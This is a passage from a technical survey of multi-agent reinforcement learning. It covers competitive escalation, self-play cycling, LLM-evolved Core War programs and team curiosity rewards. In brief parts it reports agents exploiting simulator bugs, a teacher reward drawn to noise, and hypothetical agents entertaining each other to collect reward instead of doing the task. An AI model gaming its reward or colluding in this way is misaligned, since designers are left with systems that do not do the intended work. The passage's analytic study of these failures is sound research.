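| Shelter construction | Enclose a cylinder with eight boxes | Same final score as untrained agents, reached slightly later |

The researchers plotted the scores as learning curves, with three runs for each method on most tests and six on the blueprint test, and described the differences as not drastic. Hiders had spent hundreds of millions of games building shelters, but this gave them no advantage when they had to build one around something else. Baker and colleagues think the skills were too entangled with the rest of the game for the agents to reuse them after a little retraining. They suspect that the three successes came from reusing what the network had learned about perceiving the world.

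They also tested agents saved at each of the six stages. Agents from later stages did better on the navigation tasks, which require memory, but performance on the construction tasks was unrelated to the stage. Escalation thus produced increasingly complex strategies within the game without a matching improvement in general building skill. The advantage over curiosity is much smaller on these tests than in the videos of forts.

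### Curiosity about the students

The original experiment compares competition with curiosity, which leaves open whether a curiosity reward could help competing agents progress. *AutoDIME* (Kanitscheider and Edwards, 2022) tested this indirectly. Two hiders and two seekers still played for the usual reward, while another learner, the teacher, chose where the boxes and the ramp started. The teacher earned an intrinsic reward for picking layouts in which the players seemed to have something to learn.

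They compared three such rewards. Each player has a value network, which forecasts how much reward is still to come. With *value prediction error*, the teacher earns the gap between the forecast and the actual result. With *value disagreement*, two value networks with different starting weights learn to make the same forecast, and the teacher earns half the difference between their forecasts. With *policy disagreement*, a second network learns to imitate the player, and the teacher earns more when the imitation is poor. The world was larger than in an earlier version of the game, so players were less likely to discover by chance how to use a ramp. Each condition had at least eight training runs.

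| Teacher's reward | Runs that reached ramp use | Runs that reached ramp defence |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher, random layouts | 60% | 25% |
| Policy disagreement | 60% | 36% |
| Value disagreement | 100% | 89% |
| Value prediction error | 100% | 100% |

An intrinsic reward can therefore make escalation much more reliable when it goes to whoever sets up the contest. In the first row, three quarters of the runs with random layouts never reached ramp defence, so the famous sequence is not inevitable. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) describes four stages in an even smaller version, with two hiders, one seeker, one box and one ramp.

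Value prediction error, the most successful reward in this table, is vulnerable to the noisy-TV problem. In a second experiment, Kanitscheider and Edwards trained a single agent to reach a box in a maze. A coin flip at the start of each game decided whether the agent would receive double the normal reward or none, so every step beside the box added a forecast error that learning could not remove. The teacher rewarded for value prediction error chose only the easiest mazes, where the agent reached the box at once and stayed there longest. The value-disagreement teacher was far less affected, because two networks that have both learned the average reward make similar predictions even when both are wrong about a particular game.

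### Why the sequence stopped

Baker and colleagues write that their world allows only a limited set of strategies and that play is unlikely to go beyond the six stages. Once the hiders have locked every ramp and spare box, the seekers have no tools left. In the theory's terms, the agents solved the problem problem only until they used up the objects the designers had given them.

The agents also became very good at unwelcome strategies that exploited small errors in the design and the physics simulation. An opponent gives an agent a reason to look for any advantage the software allows, whether or not the designers intended it. Hiders ran out of the play area behind boxes, and Inverse, a news site, reported that agents learned to get rid of ramps by pushing them through the outside walls at certain angles. Box surfing is partly an exploit of this kind, since a person standing on a crate cannot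 move it by pulling on it. It still counts as escalation, because it defeated the hiders' best defence and forced them to respond, but it is weak evidence that competition leads to skills useful outside the simulator.

### Going round in circles

Even where the possible moves never run out, adaptation may lead nowhere. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, explain why. Let φ(v, w) be positive if player v beats player w and negative if v loses. A game is transitive if every player has a rating f such that

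φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w).

In such a game, a player that beats the current champion also beats everyone the champion can beat. The simplest form of self-play, which trains each new player to defeat the latest one, relies on this property.

In rock-paper-scissors, a player can beat its predecessor without being better overall. If the first player always chooses rock, the second learns paper, the third scissors and the fourth rock again. Each new player beats the one before it, yet the fourth is identical to the first. Every player beats one of the three moves, loses to another and ties with the third, so its average score across them is always zero. An observer who saw only each player's match against its predecessor would conclude that the players kept improving.

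Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric two-player zero-sum game of this general kind is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. A learner can therefore improve while cycling through the same strategies. Suppose the cyclic part is rock-paper-scissors, with the winning move worth 1, and each generation also gains 0.1 in rating. Generation 3, which plays rock, loses to generation 1, which plays paper, because 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Generation 12 also plays rock, but beats generation 1 by 1.1 − 1 = 0.1. In this example, every player beats all those more than ten generations older but loses to some recent ones.

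The usual remedy is to train against a record of past opponents. In plain rock-paper-scissors, suppose the record contains one rock and one paper. Paper earns a total of 1 against these two and scissors earns 0, so the next player also plays paper. Scissors becomes the better choice only when papers outnumber rocks by more than two to one. The cycle slows down, and the shares of the three moves in the record approach one third each. The collection of players improves, but no individual player does, because the newest one still makes a single predictable move.

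In hide-and-seek, defences build on one another, which is evidence against a pure cycle. A tournament between agents from different stages would test this more directly, because it could show whether late hiders have lost the ability to counter an early style of chasing.

### Programs that fight for a computer's memory

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), a project of MIT and the company Sakana AI, measured both general improvement and cycling in a different contest. The name comes from the Red Queen hypothesis in evolutionary biology, the idea that species have to keep adapting just to keep up with others that are adapting too.

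The setting is Core War, a programming game from 1984. Two or more small programs, called warriors, share a circular memory of 8,000 cells and take turns executing one instruction each. Since nothing in the memory separates code from data, a warrior can overwrite its opponent's instructions with one that kills any process that executes it. Some warriors scatter these "bombs" through the memory, some copy themselves to many places, and others search for their opponent before attacking.

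A run begins with one warrior. In each round, the system evolves a new warrior to do well in a battle with all the previous ones, which no longer change. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, receives a short manual of the programming language and an existing warrior, and modifies the warrior's code to try to improve it. The new version is then run in the simulator to see whether the change helped. A battle with N warriors has N points, spread evenly over its length and split equally at each moment among the warriors still alive. If one of two warriors destroys the other halfway through, it earns 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 points and the loser earns 0.5, so a warrior gains by surviving and by killing early.

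The search within a round preserves variety without rewarding novelty directly. It sorts warriors into a grid by how many processes they start and how much memory they use, and keeps the best in each cell. A mediocre warrior with unusual behaviour can survive this way and later lead to a good one. Performance dropped when the researchers removed the grid.

Kumar and colleagues first ran a single round against each of 294 warriors written by people. Of these human warriors, 96.3% lost to or tied with at least one of the resulting programs, but the average program could beat or tie with only 27.9%. Training against a fixed opponent had mostly produced specialists.

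They then ran many rounds from 96 different starting warriors and tested the resulting warriors against 317 human-written programs. Over the rounds, the average warrior beat or tied with a growing share of these programs. One of the strongest, which the researchers picked out as an example, beat 80.1% and beat or tied with 84.5%. The arms race therefore produced more general warriors, and results against human-written programs are better evidence of this than victories over a warrior's own ancestors.

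It also made separate runs converge. Kumar and colleagues described each warrior's behaviour by listing its scores against all the human programs. The lists from the 96 runs grew more alike over the rounds, although the runs had started from different warriors and never interacted. The researchers suggest that separate runs drift towards an attractor, a general-purpose way of fighting. The source code did not converge, at least as measured by a text-embedding model, which turns each program into a list of numbers. Sakana AI's *Digital Red Queen*, a summary for general readers, compares this to birds and bats, which evolved wings separately.

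Convergence towards the attractor is weak. It shows up only in the statistics of many runs, and by the researchers' fit, full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Some of the convergence may also follow from the rise in generality, because two warriors that both beat most opponents will have similar lists of scores whatever their methods. The stable variety in the code doesn't prove that the strategies vary, since an embedding can reflect names and comments as well as logic.

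Kumar and colleagues did find cycles, which they counted as trios in which warrior *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c*, and *c* beats *a*. Training against up to ten previous champions produced 77% fewer of these trios than training against the latest champion alone. Yet generality rose with every length of history they tried, including the shortest. The players in the worked example above also cycle while slowly improving.

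The arms race is more one-sided than hide-and-seek, because old warriors never change and the language model that edits the warriors does not learn from the battles. Keeping every past champion as an opponent prevents cycling, but it also gradually removes the pressure to adapt. In the tenth round of a run with full history, the newest champion is one of ten opponents, and in the hundredth it would be one of a hundred, so each innovation changes the next warrior's task less than the one before.

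## Teams of curious agents exploring together

In hide-and-seek and Core War, learners gave each other new problems by competing. Teammates also change what is new to each other, by searching a room first, opening a door or walking into view. A designer who rewards a team for novelty has to decide whether "new" means a place that is new to one agent, a place that is new to the whole team, or a combination of familiar places that the agents have never occupied at the same time.

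### Private, pooled and joint counts

In a simple example, two agents explore a grid shaped like a plus sign, with a centre cell and four arms of four cells each. In each episode, both agents start in the centre, each walks to the end of one arm, and the grid then resets. An agent that enters a cell earns 1/N^0.7, where N is the number of visits to that cell so far, including this one. The formula comes from *Coordinated Exploration via Intrinsic Rewards for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Iqbal and Sha, 2019). A first visit earns 1 and a second earns 0.616, so walking down a new arm earns 4 and walking down it a second time earns 2.46.

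If each agent keeps private counts, it will walk down all four arms before repeating one, even if its partner has already searched some of them. If the agents pool their counts and enter the same fresh arm together, every cell is counted as a second visit, and each agent earns 2.46. If they take different arms, each earns 4, so they have a reason to separate. The table shows the number of cells, out of 16 in the arms, that at least one agent has seen.

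| Visit counts | After outing 1 | After outing 2 | After outing 3 | After outing 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private, both agents take the arms in the same order | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| Private, each agent takes them in a random order (average) | 7 | 12 | 15 | 16 |
| Pooled | 8 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

Under joint counts, N is the number of times the two agents have occupied their current combination of cells, and both receive the same reward. Two agents can be sent down four arms in 16 ways, and each way earns the full reward of 4 the first time. The pair needs 16 outings to try them all and may well begin by sending both agents down the same arm.

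Joint counts are a slow way to search the grid, but they help when a treasure appears only if both agents stand at the end of the north arm. Pooled counts discourage that combination and private counts leave it to chance, while joint counts keep rewarding the pair for new combinations until it has tried them all. The number of combinations rises quickly with the size of the team, since five agents can choose among four arms in 4⁵ = 1,024 ways.

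### Five rewards for a treasure hunt

Iqbal and Sha give every agent its own visit counts but let an agent's reward depend on how novel all its teammates would find its position. They require that this reward not rise when a place becomes more familiar to a teammate, and that it approach zero as the place becomes familiar to the agent itself. The second rule, which they call inner-directedness, keeps an agent from repeatedly returning to the same places at the "persuasion" of others.

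Suppose agent A has entered a cell four times and agent B once. The cell's novelty is 0.379 for A and 1 for B, and the average is 0.689. Four of the rewards then work as follows.

| Reward | What it pays | A earns there | B earns there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | The agent's own novelty | 0.379 | 1 |
| Minimum | The lowest novelty that any agent assigns to the place | 0.379 | 0.379 |
| Covering | Own novelty, but only where it is above the team's average | 0 | 1 |
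| Burrowing | Own novelty, but only where it is below the team's average | 0.379 | 0 |

The fifth, leader-follower, gives one agent the burrowing reward and the rest the covering reward. The burrowing reward makes an agent continue into the region it already knows best until it reaches a dead end. The covering reward seems to break the first rule, since an agent can start receiving reward for a place when a teammate's growing familiarity with it lowers the average.

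Iqbal and Sha tested these rewards on treasure hunts in a gridworld and in VizDoom, a research platform built on the game Doom. In the gridworld, the environment replaced one action in ten with a random one, and wormholes opened from time to time and sent agents back to the start. Depending on the task, the agents had to collect all the treasures between them, gather at the same treasure, or each collect an assigned one. The table gives the average number of treasures, out of two, that two agents found over six runs. Its last row shows results for a selector that chooses among the five rewards.

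| Reward | Grid: all | Grid: same | Grid: assigned | Doom: all | Doom: same | Doom: assigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.14 | 2.00 | 1.39 | 0.94 | 1.52 | 0.18 |
| Minimum | 1.62 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 1.57 | 1.53 | 0.64 |
| Covering | 0.13 | 1.11 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Burrowing | 1.98 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 1.94 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| Leader-follower | 0.18 | 1.73 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 1.93 | 0.20 |
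| Selector | 2.00 | 1.83 | 2.00 | 1.98 | 1.23 | 1.64 |

No single reward did well everywhere. Burrowing was best when the agents had to divide the map but poor when they had to meet. Agents rewarded for private novelty nearly always failed to collect both treasures in the grid, yet they performed perfectly when both needed the same one. Under the minimum reward, if one agent was the first to explore every region with a treasure, its teammates had no reason to go there and never learned about the treasure.

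Iqbal and Sha built the selector by giving each agent a network with a separate set of outputs for each reward. All the outputs learn from all the stored experience, whichever reward guided the agents at the time. At the start of each episode, the selector picks one reward for the whole team, and it learns to pick the rewards that lead to more treasure more often. A bonus for varied choices keeps it from settling on one reward too soon.

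With assigned treasures in the grid, the selector found both treasures in all six runs. In the two runs that Iqbal and Sha examined closely, it was choosing burrowing when the agents finally solved the task, although burrowing alone averaged only 0.67. Agents that burrow commit to a region and may pick the wrong one, whereas the selector can wait until each agent happens to be burrowing towards its own treasure. Trying out all the rewards can also hurt performance. When agents had to meet at one treasure, the selector did worse than leader-follower both in Doom and in the grid with three agents, where it found 1.80 treasures against 3.00. Iqbal and Sha suspect that this task requires an early commitment.

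The team learned less efficiently with joint counts than with the selector in all three grid tasks. But none of these tasks required a rare combination of positions to earn the reward, the case where joint counts should have an advantage.

### When one agent in the right place is not enough

In *Curiosity-Driven Multi-Agent Exploration with Mixed Objectives*, Delos Reyes, Son and colleagues (2022) made the same kind of comparison with prediction-error curiosity. Agents had to reach one distant landmark together or split between two landmarks on opposite sides of a map. They received an extrinsic reward only when all were near their landmarks at the same time. The table gives normalised scores from ten runs with two agents and five with four.

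| Curiosity reward | One landmark, 2 agents | One landmark, 4 agents | Two landmarks, 2 agents | Two landmarks, 4 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| The agent's own forecast error | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Error of one forecaster for the whole team | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| Lowest error among the agents' forecasters | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Own error plus team error | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.66 |

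Giving each agent its own curiosity helped when all the agents had to go to the same place. When they had to separate, it made almost no difference to two agents and halved the score of four. The lowest-error reward helped when agents had to separate but failed completely with four agents and one landmark, perhaps because it stops rewarding visits to a place once any teammate can predict it. The sum of individual and team errors, which Delos Reyes and colleagues proposed, was best or joint best in every column. However, another table in the same paper lists its score for two agents and two landmarks as 0.68 instead of 0.82, which would be below the lowest-error reward's 0.76.

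The case for joint novelty is stronger in tasks that punish an agent for doing its half of the best plan alone. Toquebiau, Benamar and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Intrinsic Motivation for Coordinated Exploration in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built an artificial example in which two agents move along a line. If both are at the right spots, they earn 12 points per step. For positions x and y and best spots x* and y*, the reward near this peak is

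12 − (δ/D)·[(x − x*)² + (y − y*)²],

where D is the number of positions and δ sets how narrow the peak is. With D = 40 and δ = 30, the reward has already dropped to zero if one agent is in place and the other is four steps away. Elsewhere, a broad slope leads the agents towards a safe corner worth zero. An agent that goes to its best spot while its partner is still wandering is usually worse off, so both tend to learn to avoid it.

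The JIM method computes one novelty reward from all the agents' observations together and gives it to every agent. It multiplies a measure of how unfamiliar the combined observation is compared with all previous training by a measure of how different it is from the rest of the current episode. A comparison version, private novelty, applies the same formula separately to each agent. With the narrowest peak, agents without a novelty reward never earned a positive score in 15 runs, while agents with joint novelty did well on average and those with private novelty fell in between. In a version with four agents, the agents found the peak in 8 of 11 runs with joint novelty, 2 with no novelty reward and none with private novelty.

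Toquebiau and colleagues then tested two agents in a continuous world with coloured landmarks. The agents earned 10 points per step if both stood on red, 2 if both stood on blue and 1 if both stood on yellow. A single agent on blue or yellow earned half a point. With joint novelty rewards, the agents learned to stand on red in more than half of 11 runs and on blue in the others. With private novelty rewards, they learned to stand on red in two runs, but often only one agent stood on a landmark, a worse result than agents usually reached with no novelty reward. When the task was to push a box into a corner, joint and private novelty did equally well, because one agent could push the box alone and the team gained nothing from trying combinations.

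### Rewarding influence on a teammate

Most combinations of positions are irrelevant, because what one agent does usually has no effect on the other. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration*, therefore add a reward for reaching the few situations where it does. Each agent has a private visit-count bonus, and agent 1 also earns

log [ p(s₂′ | s₁, s₂, a₁, a₂) / p(s₂′ | s₂, a₂) ],

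where s and a are the agents' states and actions and s₂′ is agent 2's next state. The numerator predicts agent 2's next state with knowledge of agent 1, and the denominator does so without it.

Suppose agent 2 keeps walking into a door that opens only while agent 1 stands on a switch, and agent 1 has so far stood there one time in ten. Based on agent 2 alone, the chance of it getting through is 0.1. When agent 1 is on the switch, agent 2 is certain to get through, so agent 1 earns ln(1/0.1) = 2.303. This reward falls as agent 1 stands there more often, reaching 0.105 at nine times in ten. The average reward is highest when agent 1 is there half the time, so this reward alone would favour opening and closing the door at random.

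A second version rewards agent 1 for the *value* of its influence on agent 2. It multiplies the reward that agent 2 can expect from its new state by 1 − p(s₂′ | s₂, a₂)/p(s₂′ | s₁, s₂, a₁, a₂), which is 0.9 when agent 1 is on the switch in the first case. That expected reward includes agent 2's curiosity reward, so agent 1 gains more from opening a door onto unexplored rooms than onto familiar ones.

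Wang and colleagues tested both versions in a 30 by 30 maze with two rooms, where one agent had to hold the door open from a switch on either side while the other went through. The team earned 1,000 points when both agents were in the far room. Both versions learned the task much more efficiently than the alternatives, which included Iqbal and Sha's selector and a central controller rewarded for joint novelty. The central controller found the solution, but it spent a lot of time on combinations that didn't help.

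A second maze had four rooms and six pairs of interacting switches and doors, only two of which helped the agents reach the reward. After 7,400 training updates, the plain influence reward was still similar at three doors, while the value-based version was concentrated on the two useful pairs. Another task required two agents to push a heavy box in the same direction at the same time. Agents trained with the influence rewards solved it quickly, because an agent affects its partner's push whenever the box moves. Almost every other method struggled to earn any reward. Each comparison covers five runs, and the worlds were small enough for the researchers to estimate the probabilities by counting.

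### Three ways to measure a team's coverage

A designer can also reward agents directly for spreading their visits evenly across states, using state entropy as the measure. *Towards Principled Multi-Agent Task Agnostic Exploration* (Zamboni, Mutti and Restelli, 2025) distinguishes three versions for teams. Individual entropy measures how evenly one agent spreads its visits, and joint entropy measures how evenly the team covers all combinations of positions. Mixture entropy measures how even the average of the agents' visit distributions is, regardless of which agent made each visit.

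The plus-shaped grid shows how they differ. To simplify the calculation, the table treats each arm as a single place. The last column gives the average mixture entropy per outing. An outing's entropy is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 if the agents take different arms and zero if they take the same one.

| Plan | Individual | Mixture | Joint | Mixture, single outing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent picks any arm at random | 1.39 | 1.39 | 2.77 | 0.52 |
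| A picks north or south, B picks east or west | 0.69 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| Both take the same randomly chosen arm | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 |

Over many outings, mixture entropy does not distinguish between these plans. Over a single outing, it favours the plan that divides the grid. Zamboni and colleagues prove that for N agents following any fixed plan,

H(joint)/N ≤ average individual H ≤ H(mixture) ≤ H(joint) + ln N.

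They also bound how far the entropy in a limited number of episodes can differ from its long-run value. For joint entropy, the bound grows with the square root of the number of joint positions. For mixture entropy, it grows with the square root of the number of single-agent positions divided by N. On the full grid of 17 cells, two agents have 17² = 289 joint positions, so the bound for joint entropy is √(289/(17/2)), or about 5.8, times as loose. With four agents it is about 140 times as loose. These are worst-case limits, but they suggest why a team that explores joint positions well in theory may do badly in the few episodes it gets.

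In the experiments, two agents had to explore a pair of rooms in episodes of 50 steps, and one of them had to stay on a switch to keep the door open. When rewarded for joint entropy, they produced many different combinations of positions without covering the rooms evenly. When rewarded for individual entropy, each agent concentrated on the area it could reach without help. Rewarding mixture entropy led them to cover different areas. The researchers then used the trained policies as a starting point for a task with a goal in the far corner. Policies trained on mixture entropy learned the task faster and performed better, while those trained on individual entropy did worse than untrained ones. Each result averages four runs.

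This seems to contradict Toquebiau and colleagues' results in favour of joint novelty. The results may differ because the two rewards measure exploration over different lengths of time. JIM's novelty reward fades as combinations become familiar, so it keeps pushing the team towards new ones over a long training run, whereas an entropy reward judged over 50 steps can be high even if the agents never leave a small area.

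An entropy reward also complicates the mathematics of games. In an ordinary Markov game, each visit to a cell is worth a fixed amount, and an agent's total reward is the sum over its visits. With an entropy reward, a visit is worth less if the agent goes to that cell often. In *Convex Markov Games*, Gemp, Haupt and colleagues (2025) study games in which each player's reward can be any continuous function of how often everyone visits each state and takes each action there, provided that the function, like entropy, is concave in the player's own frequencies.

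Gemp and colleagues prove that every such game has a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, in which each player uses a single policy and cannot gain by changing it alone. The policy may choose actions at random. The usual proof for Markov games fails here because it relies on value functions, which these rewards do not provide, and on convexity, meaning that a blend of two best replies is also a best reply. That holds for visit frequencies but not for policies. Instead, they show that the set of best replies can always shrink continuously to a single point, which lets them apply a more general theorem.

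The result does not show that learners will reach an equilibrium, that there is only one, or that agents explore thoroughly at equilibrium. It also covers only rewards that depend on visits, which excludes curiosity based on a forecaster that is still learning. The algorithm Gemp and colleagues propose has no convergence guarantee and computes all players' policies centrally.

Experiments by Gemp and colleagues suggest that an entropy bonus can influence which equilibrium players reach, even if the bonus is later removed. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players are better off if both cooperate, but in any single round each gains by defecting. When training began with an entropy bonus that was gradually reduced to zero, the players ended up cooperating 73% of the time after a round of mutual cooperation and earned 0.47 each. Two other methods settled on constant defection, which earned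 each player 0.33. The bonus rewarded players for spreading their visits across the game's states, so they had to experience mutual cooperation early on, and that experience had a lasting effect. The final policies were close to an equilibrium of the original game, so neither player gave up much by cooperating.

### A teammate as a noisy television

What a curious agent observes determines whether teammates can distract it. On the plus-shaped grid, an agent that counts only its own positions has 17 states to visit, and its partner can't add to them. If it also counts where it sees its partner, it has 289 states, and it can experience 17 of them while standing still, as long as its partner keeps moving.

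Pan and colleagues report that this kind of distraction persists late into training. For comparison, they tested a single-agent curiosity method that filters out noise but does not try to infer what teammates intend. In 6 of their 15 tasks, this method scored lower than the same learning algorithm without curiosity, which supports Delos Reyes and colleagues' finding that simple curiosity does not reliably help teams. Pan and colleagues also measured each agent's contribution in a task where agents balance an object together.

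| Number of agents | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-agent curiosity | 12.3 | 13.7 | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| CERMIC | 14.4 | 16.7 | 16.4 | 17.3 |

The first row rises before it falls and ends about where it started, although Pan and colleagues describe it as a decline caused by teammates' behaviour. The gap between the methods is better evidence, since it grows from 2.1 with two agents to 5.2 with eight. Even so, the results cover only one task, and larger teams can run into problems other than distraction.

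CERMIC tries to make a teammate's seemingly random behavior learnable. Each agent keeps a graph of the teammates it has detected, with their predicted states and their positions relative to each other. It uses this graph to estimate the teammates' intentions, and the estimate adjusts how its curiosity module filters new information. The estimate has more influence when it is consistent with the previous estimate and the last extrinsic reward, so poor guesses early in training have little effect. The agent earns intrinsic reward for the events from which the module would learn most.

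Teams with CERMIC scored highest in 11 of the 15 tasks and tied for first in another. They often learned more slowly at first because the agents had to work out each other's intentions from limited views. Starting with a pre-trained intention model sped up their learning. When Pan and colleagues removed the part that filters noise, the average score in a flocking task fell from 1.06 to 0.72 and the spread between runs quadrupled.

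Agents trained with CERMIC crossed paths more often than agents without curiosity, and their meetings usually produced a surge of intrinsic reward. Pan and colleagues interpret this as agents approaching each other to gather information for their own plans. The agents' high scores fit that interpretation, but plots of their paths cannot show whether a particular meeting was useful.

### Rewarding agents for what their teammates see

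In *MIR*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025) introduce a "mutual intrinsic reward", which rewards an agent for the novelty of its teammates' observations. The agent also receives the team's extrinsic reward and a reward for the novelty of its own observations. The motivating example is a maze in which one agent has to unlock a door for another. The first agent may see nothing new when it opens the door, but doing so changes what its partner can see and reach.

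In one version, the system compares each teammate's latest observation with the most similar of its earlier ones. Each agent's reward is the largest of these differences, multiplied by a weight that depends on the agent's own novelty. If two agents' own novelty rewards are 1 and 0, and the setting that controls the contrast between weights is 1, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. Chen and colleagues use these weights so that agents do not neglect their own exploration.

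They describe the method as encouraging actions that affect teammates, but the formula rewards novelty no matter who caused it, so an agent also earns reward when its partner enters a new room unaided. Wang and colleagues had tried a similar approach in their two-room maze, giving each agent its teammate's immediate curiosity reward. The agents learned to get through the door, though more slowly than with the influence rewards. When the researchers also added the teammate's expected future reward, the signal became too noisy to be useful.

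Chen and colleagues tested the mutual reward in 15 small mazes with doors, keys and switches, where two or three agents all had to reach a goal. The team scored zero if it failed and close to 2 if it finished quickly. Adding the mutual reward to a single-agent method called DEIR raised the score in 14 of the 15 mazes, including from 0.13 to 1.44 in one 12 by 12 maze. Adding it to NovelD, another single-agent method, raised the score in ten mazes and lowered it in four. These figures are the highest averages that each method reached in any of its runs, which favours methods with erratic results.

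The same reward could lead agents to entertain each other. Suppose two agents can see each other in front of a locked door. A moves about, turns round, picks up the key and puts it down again. This gives B new observations, so B earns its own novelty reward and A earns the mutual one. B can do the same for A. As in the two-move game with a shared reward, both agents gain by varying their behaviour, and they could keep collecting reward without opening the door. If the designer wanted them to reach the goal, this would be tacit collusion.

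The weights would reduce this incentive but not remove it, because two equally entertained agents would each keep half of the mutual reward. Inner-directedness, which stops an agent from earning reward when its own surroundings have become familiar, would not prevent it either, since each agent keeps the other's surroundings new.

How long the agents could keep entertaining each other depends on how the system measures novelty. NovelD's measure fades as its network trains on more observations, so a repeated performance would gradually earn less reward. The DEIR version compares an observation with earlier ones in the same sequence, so if that sequence restarts with every episode, the same performance could earn reward again each time. In a small maze with few objects, though, the agents would soon run out of new things to show each other within an episode.

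Chen and colleagues report no mutual entertainment, but they did not test for it, and they publish scores rather than an analysis of behaviour. In the mazes with high scores, the agents were clearly not spending most of their time entertaining each other. In the hardest mazes, even the improved methods scored close to zero, so the agents could have been doing almost anything. Researchers could test for mutual entertainment by recording how long agents stay in view of each other while the door is shut, then hiding each agent from its partner's observations. If the agents had been entertaining each other, they should then spend less time together and more time at the door.

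## Societies of novelty-seeking image makers

In simulations of artistic communities, the agents' only task is to interest each other, which would have distracted the agents in Chen and colleagues' mazes from opening a door. *The Digital Clockwork Muse* (Saunders and Gero, 2001) describes a small society of agents that make abstract images, judge how novel they are and send the most interesting ones to each other. Its title refers to *The Clockwork Muse*, a book in which the psychologist Colin Martindale argues that artists' constant need for novelty makes changes of style predictable.

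The model follows another psychologist, Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi. In his account, individuals make new works, a "field" of other people judges them, and the accepted works join a shared "domain" from which individuals learn. Each agent in the society is both a maker and one of the judges.

### A taste for moderate novelty

Each image comes from a mathematical formula that sets the colour of each point based on its position. Agents make new images by recombining formulas and altering them at random. They judge the results with a self-organising map, a small neural network whose cells come to resemble the images an agent has seen. In *Modeling social creativity with large-scale multi-agent systems* (Motz, 2025), the system reduced each 32 × 32 pixel image to its edges before agents judged it. An image is novel if it differs from even the closest cell. Because the map keeps adjusting, an image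 that appears repeatedly loses its novelty.

Prediction-error curiosity has no upper limit on the surprise it rewards. These agents instead follow the Wundt curve, named after the psychologist Wilhelm Wundt, on which interest rises with novelty up to a preferred level and then falls. Motz, who rebuilt the system on a larger scale, writes interest as

H(x) = R(x) − 1.2 P(x),

where x is novelty on a scale from 0 to 1. R is a reward and P a punishment, and both climb from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve. The reward is halfway up at 0.2 below the agent's preferred level, and the punishment at 0.2 above it. The table gives the resulting interest for three agents.

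| Novelty of the image | Agent that prefers 0.3 | Agent that prefers 0.5 | Agent that prefers 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | −0.09 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | −0.20 | −0.09 | 0.40 |

The falling half of the curve protects an agent from static that stays far above its preferred level, but not from milder noise. A screen that always scored 0.5, and that the middle agent could not learn to predict, would hold that agent's interest indefinitely.

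### Sending images and paying credit

In each round, an agent first re-rates its current image, whose novelty may have faded. It then rates the images that others have sent, adds them to its memory and credits their makers by sending them its ratings. If it prefers a received image to its current one, it adopts that image, and also submits it to the domain if its interest is high enough. Next it breeds a new image from its current one. If the new image is interesting enough, the agent sends it on. An agent whose average interest has fallen too low is bored, and looks for something better in the domain.

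No step in this procedure, which Motz reprints, uses the credit. Receiving credit does not improve an agent's abilities, and the agent does not learn which images earn it. Agents influence each other only through images. Every image an agent receives makes similar ones less novel to it, and when it adopts an image, it starts its next works from that image, which redirects its search.

Saunders and Gero varied how much novelty the agents preferred. Agents with matching preferences formed cliques, groups whose members communicated mostly with each other, and the styles of the images diverged.

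Much of this follows from the set-up, because agents credit images that suit their taste. But shared taste isn't quite enough, because novelty also depends on memory. Two agents that prefer the same level of novelty but have different histories could find each other's work far too strange. Members of a clique probably avoid this by exchanging images, which keeps their memories similar, so an image that is moderately new to its maker is likely to be moderately new to the others.

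The cliques settled on output that interested all their members. "Tacit collusion" is the wrong term for this, because no agent changed its behaviour to earn credit and the designers hoped to see mutual interest. *Multi-Agent Based Models of Social Creativity*, a later chapter about the system, describes the experiments as small-scale investigations.

### Cliques without artificial constraints

Motz writes that the original system needed artificial constraints to produce cliques, and tested whether larger societies would form cliques without them. Tastes varied continuously around 0.5, populations ranged from 20 to 500, and agents sent their images to randomly chosen recipients. Motz required modularity to stay above 0.3 for at least 1,000 steps. Modularity compares the share of links that fall inside groups with the share expected if the links were random.

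No population met this standard. Modularity peaked between 0.35 and 0.37 within the first 100 steps and settled below 0.1 after about 2,000. In one run with 100 agents, modularity also fell well below 0.1 after a brief peak of 0.32, although a plot of the run seemed to show four distinct clusters.

Even the early peak may mean little, because networks with few links often score high by chance. If the network kept every link ever made, as its growing connectedness suggests, random mailing would eventually link almost everybody, which could explain part of the later fall. The runs provide no evidence of lasting cliques, but agents may still have favoured work from some senders over others.

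In a control run, all 20 agents had the same taste, and every agent ended up linked to every other, as one might expect. Yet their average interest settled at about 0.12, the lowest of any condition, while the others reached up to 0.17. This is possibly because agents with identical tastes send each other so many images of the same kind that they lose interest sooner.

### Societies of up to 250 agents

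Motz, Verhoef and Saunders (2026), in *A Training-Free Novelty Detection Framework for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Social Creativity Simulations*, refined this version and ran it with 50, 100 and 250 agents. Training a separate novelty detector for each agent had kept earlier simulations to about 20. Here all agents share one ready-made image-recognition network, which turns every image into a list of 128 numbers, and each agent keeps a private memory of up to 1,000 lists. An image's novelty to an agent is

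ν = d̄ / σ,

where d̄ is the average distance to the 15 most similar images in the agent's memory and σ is the standard deviation of those 15 distances.

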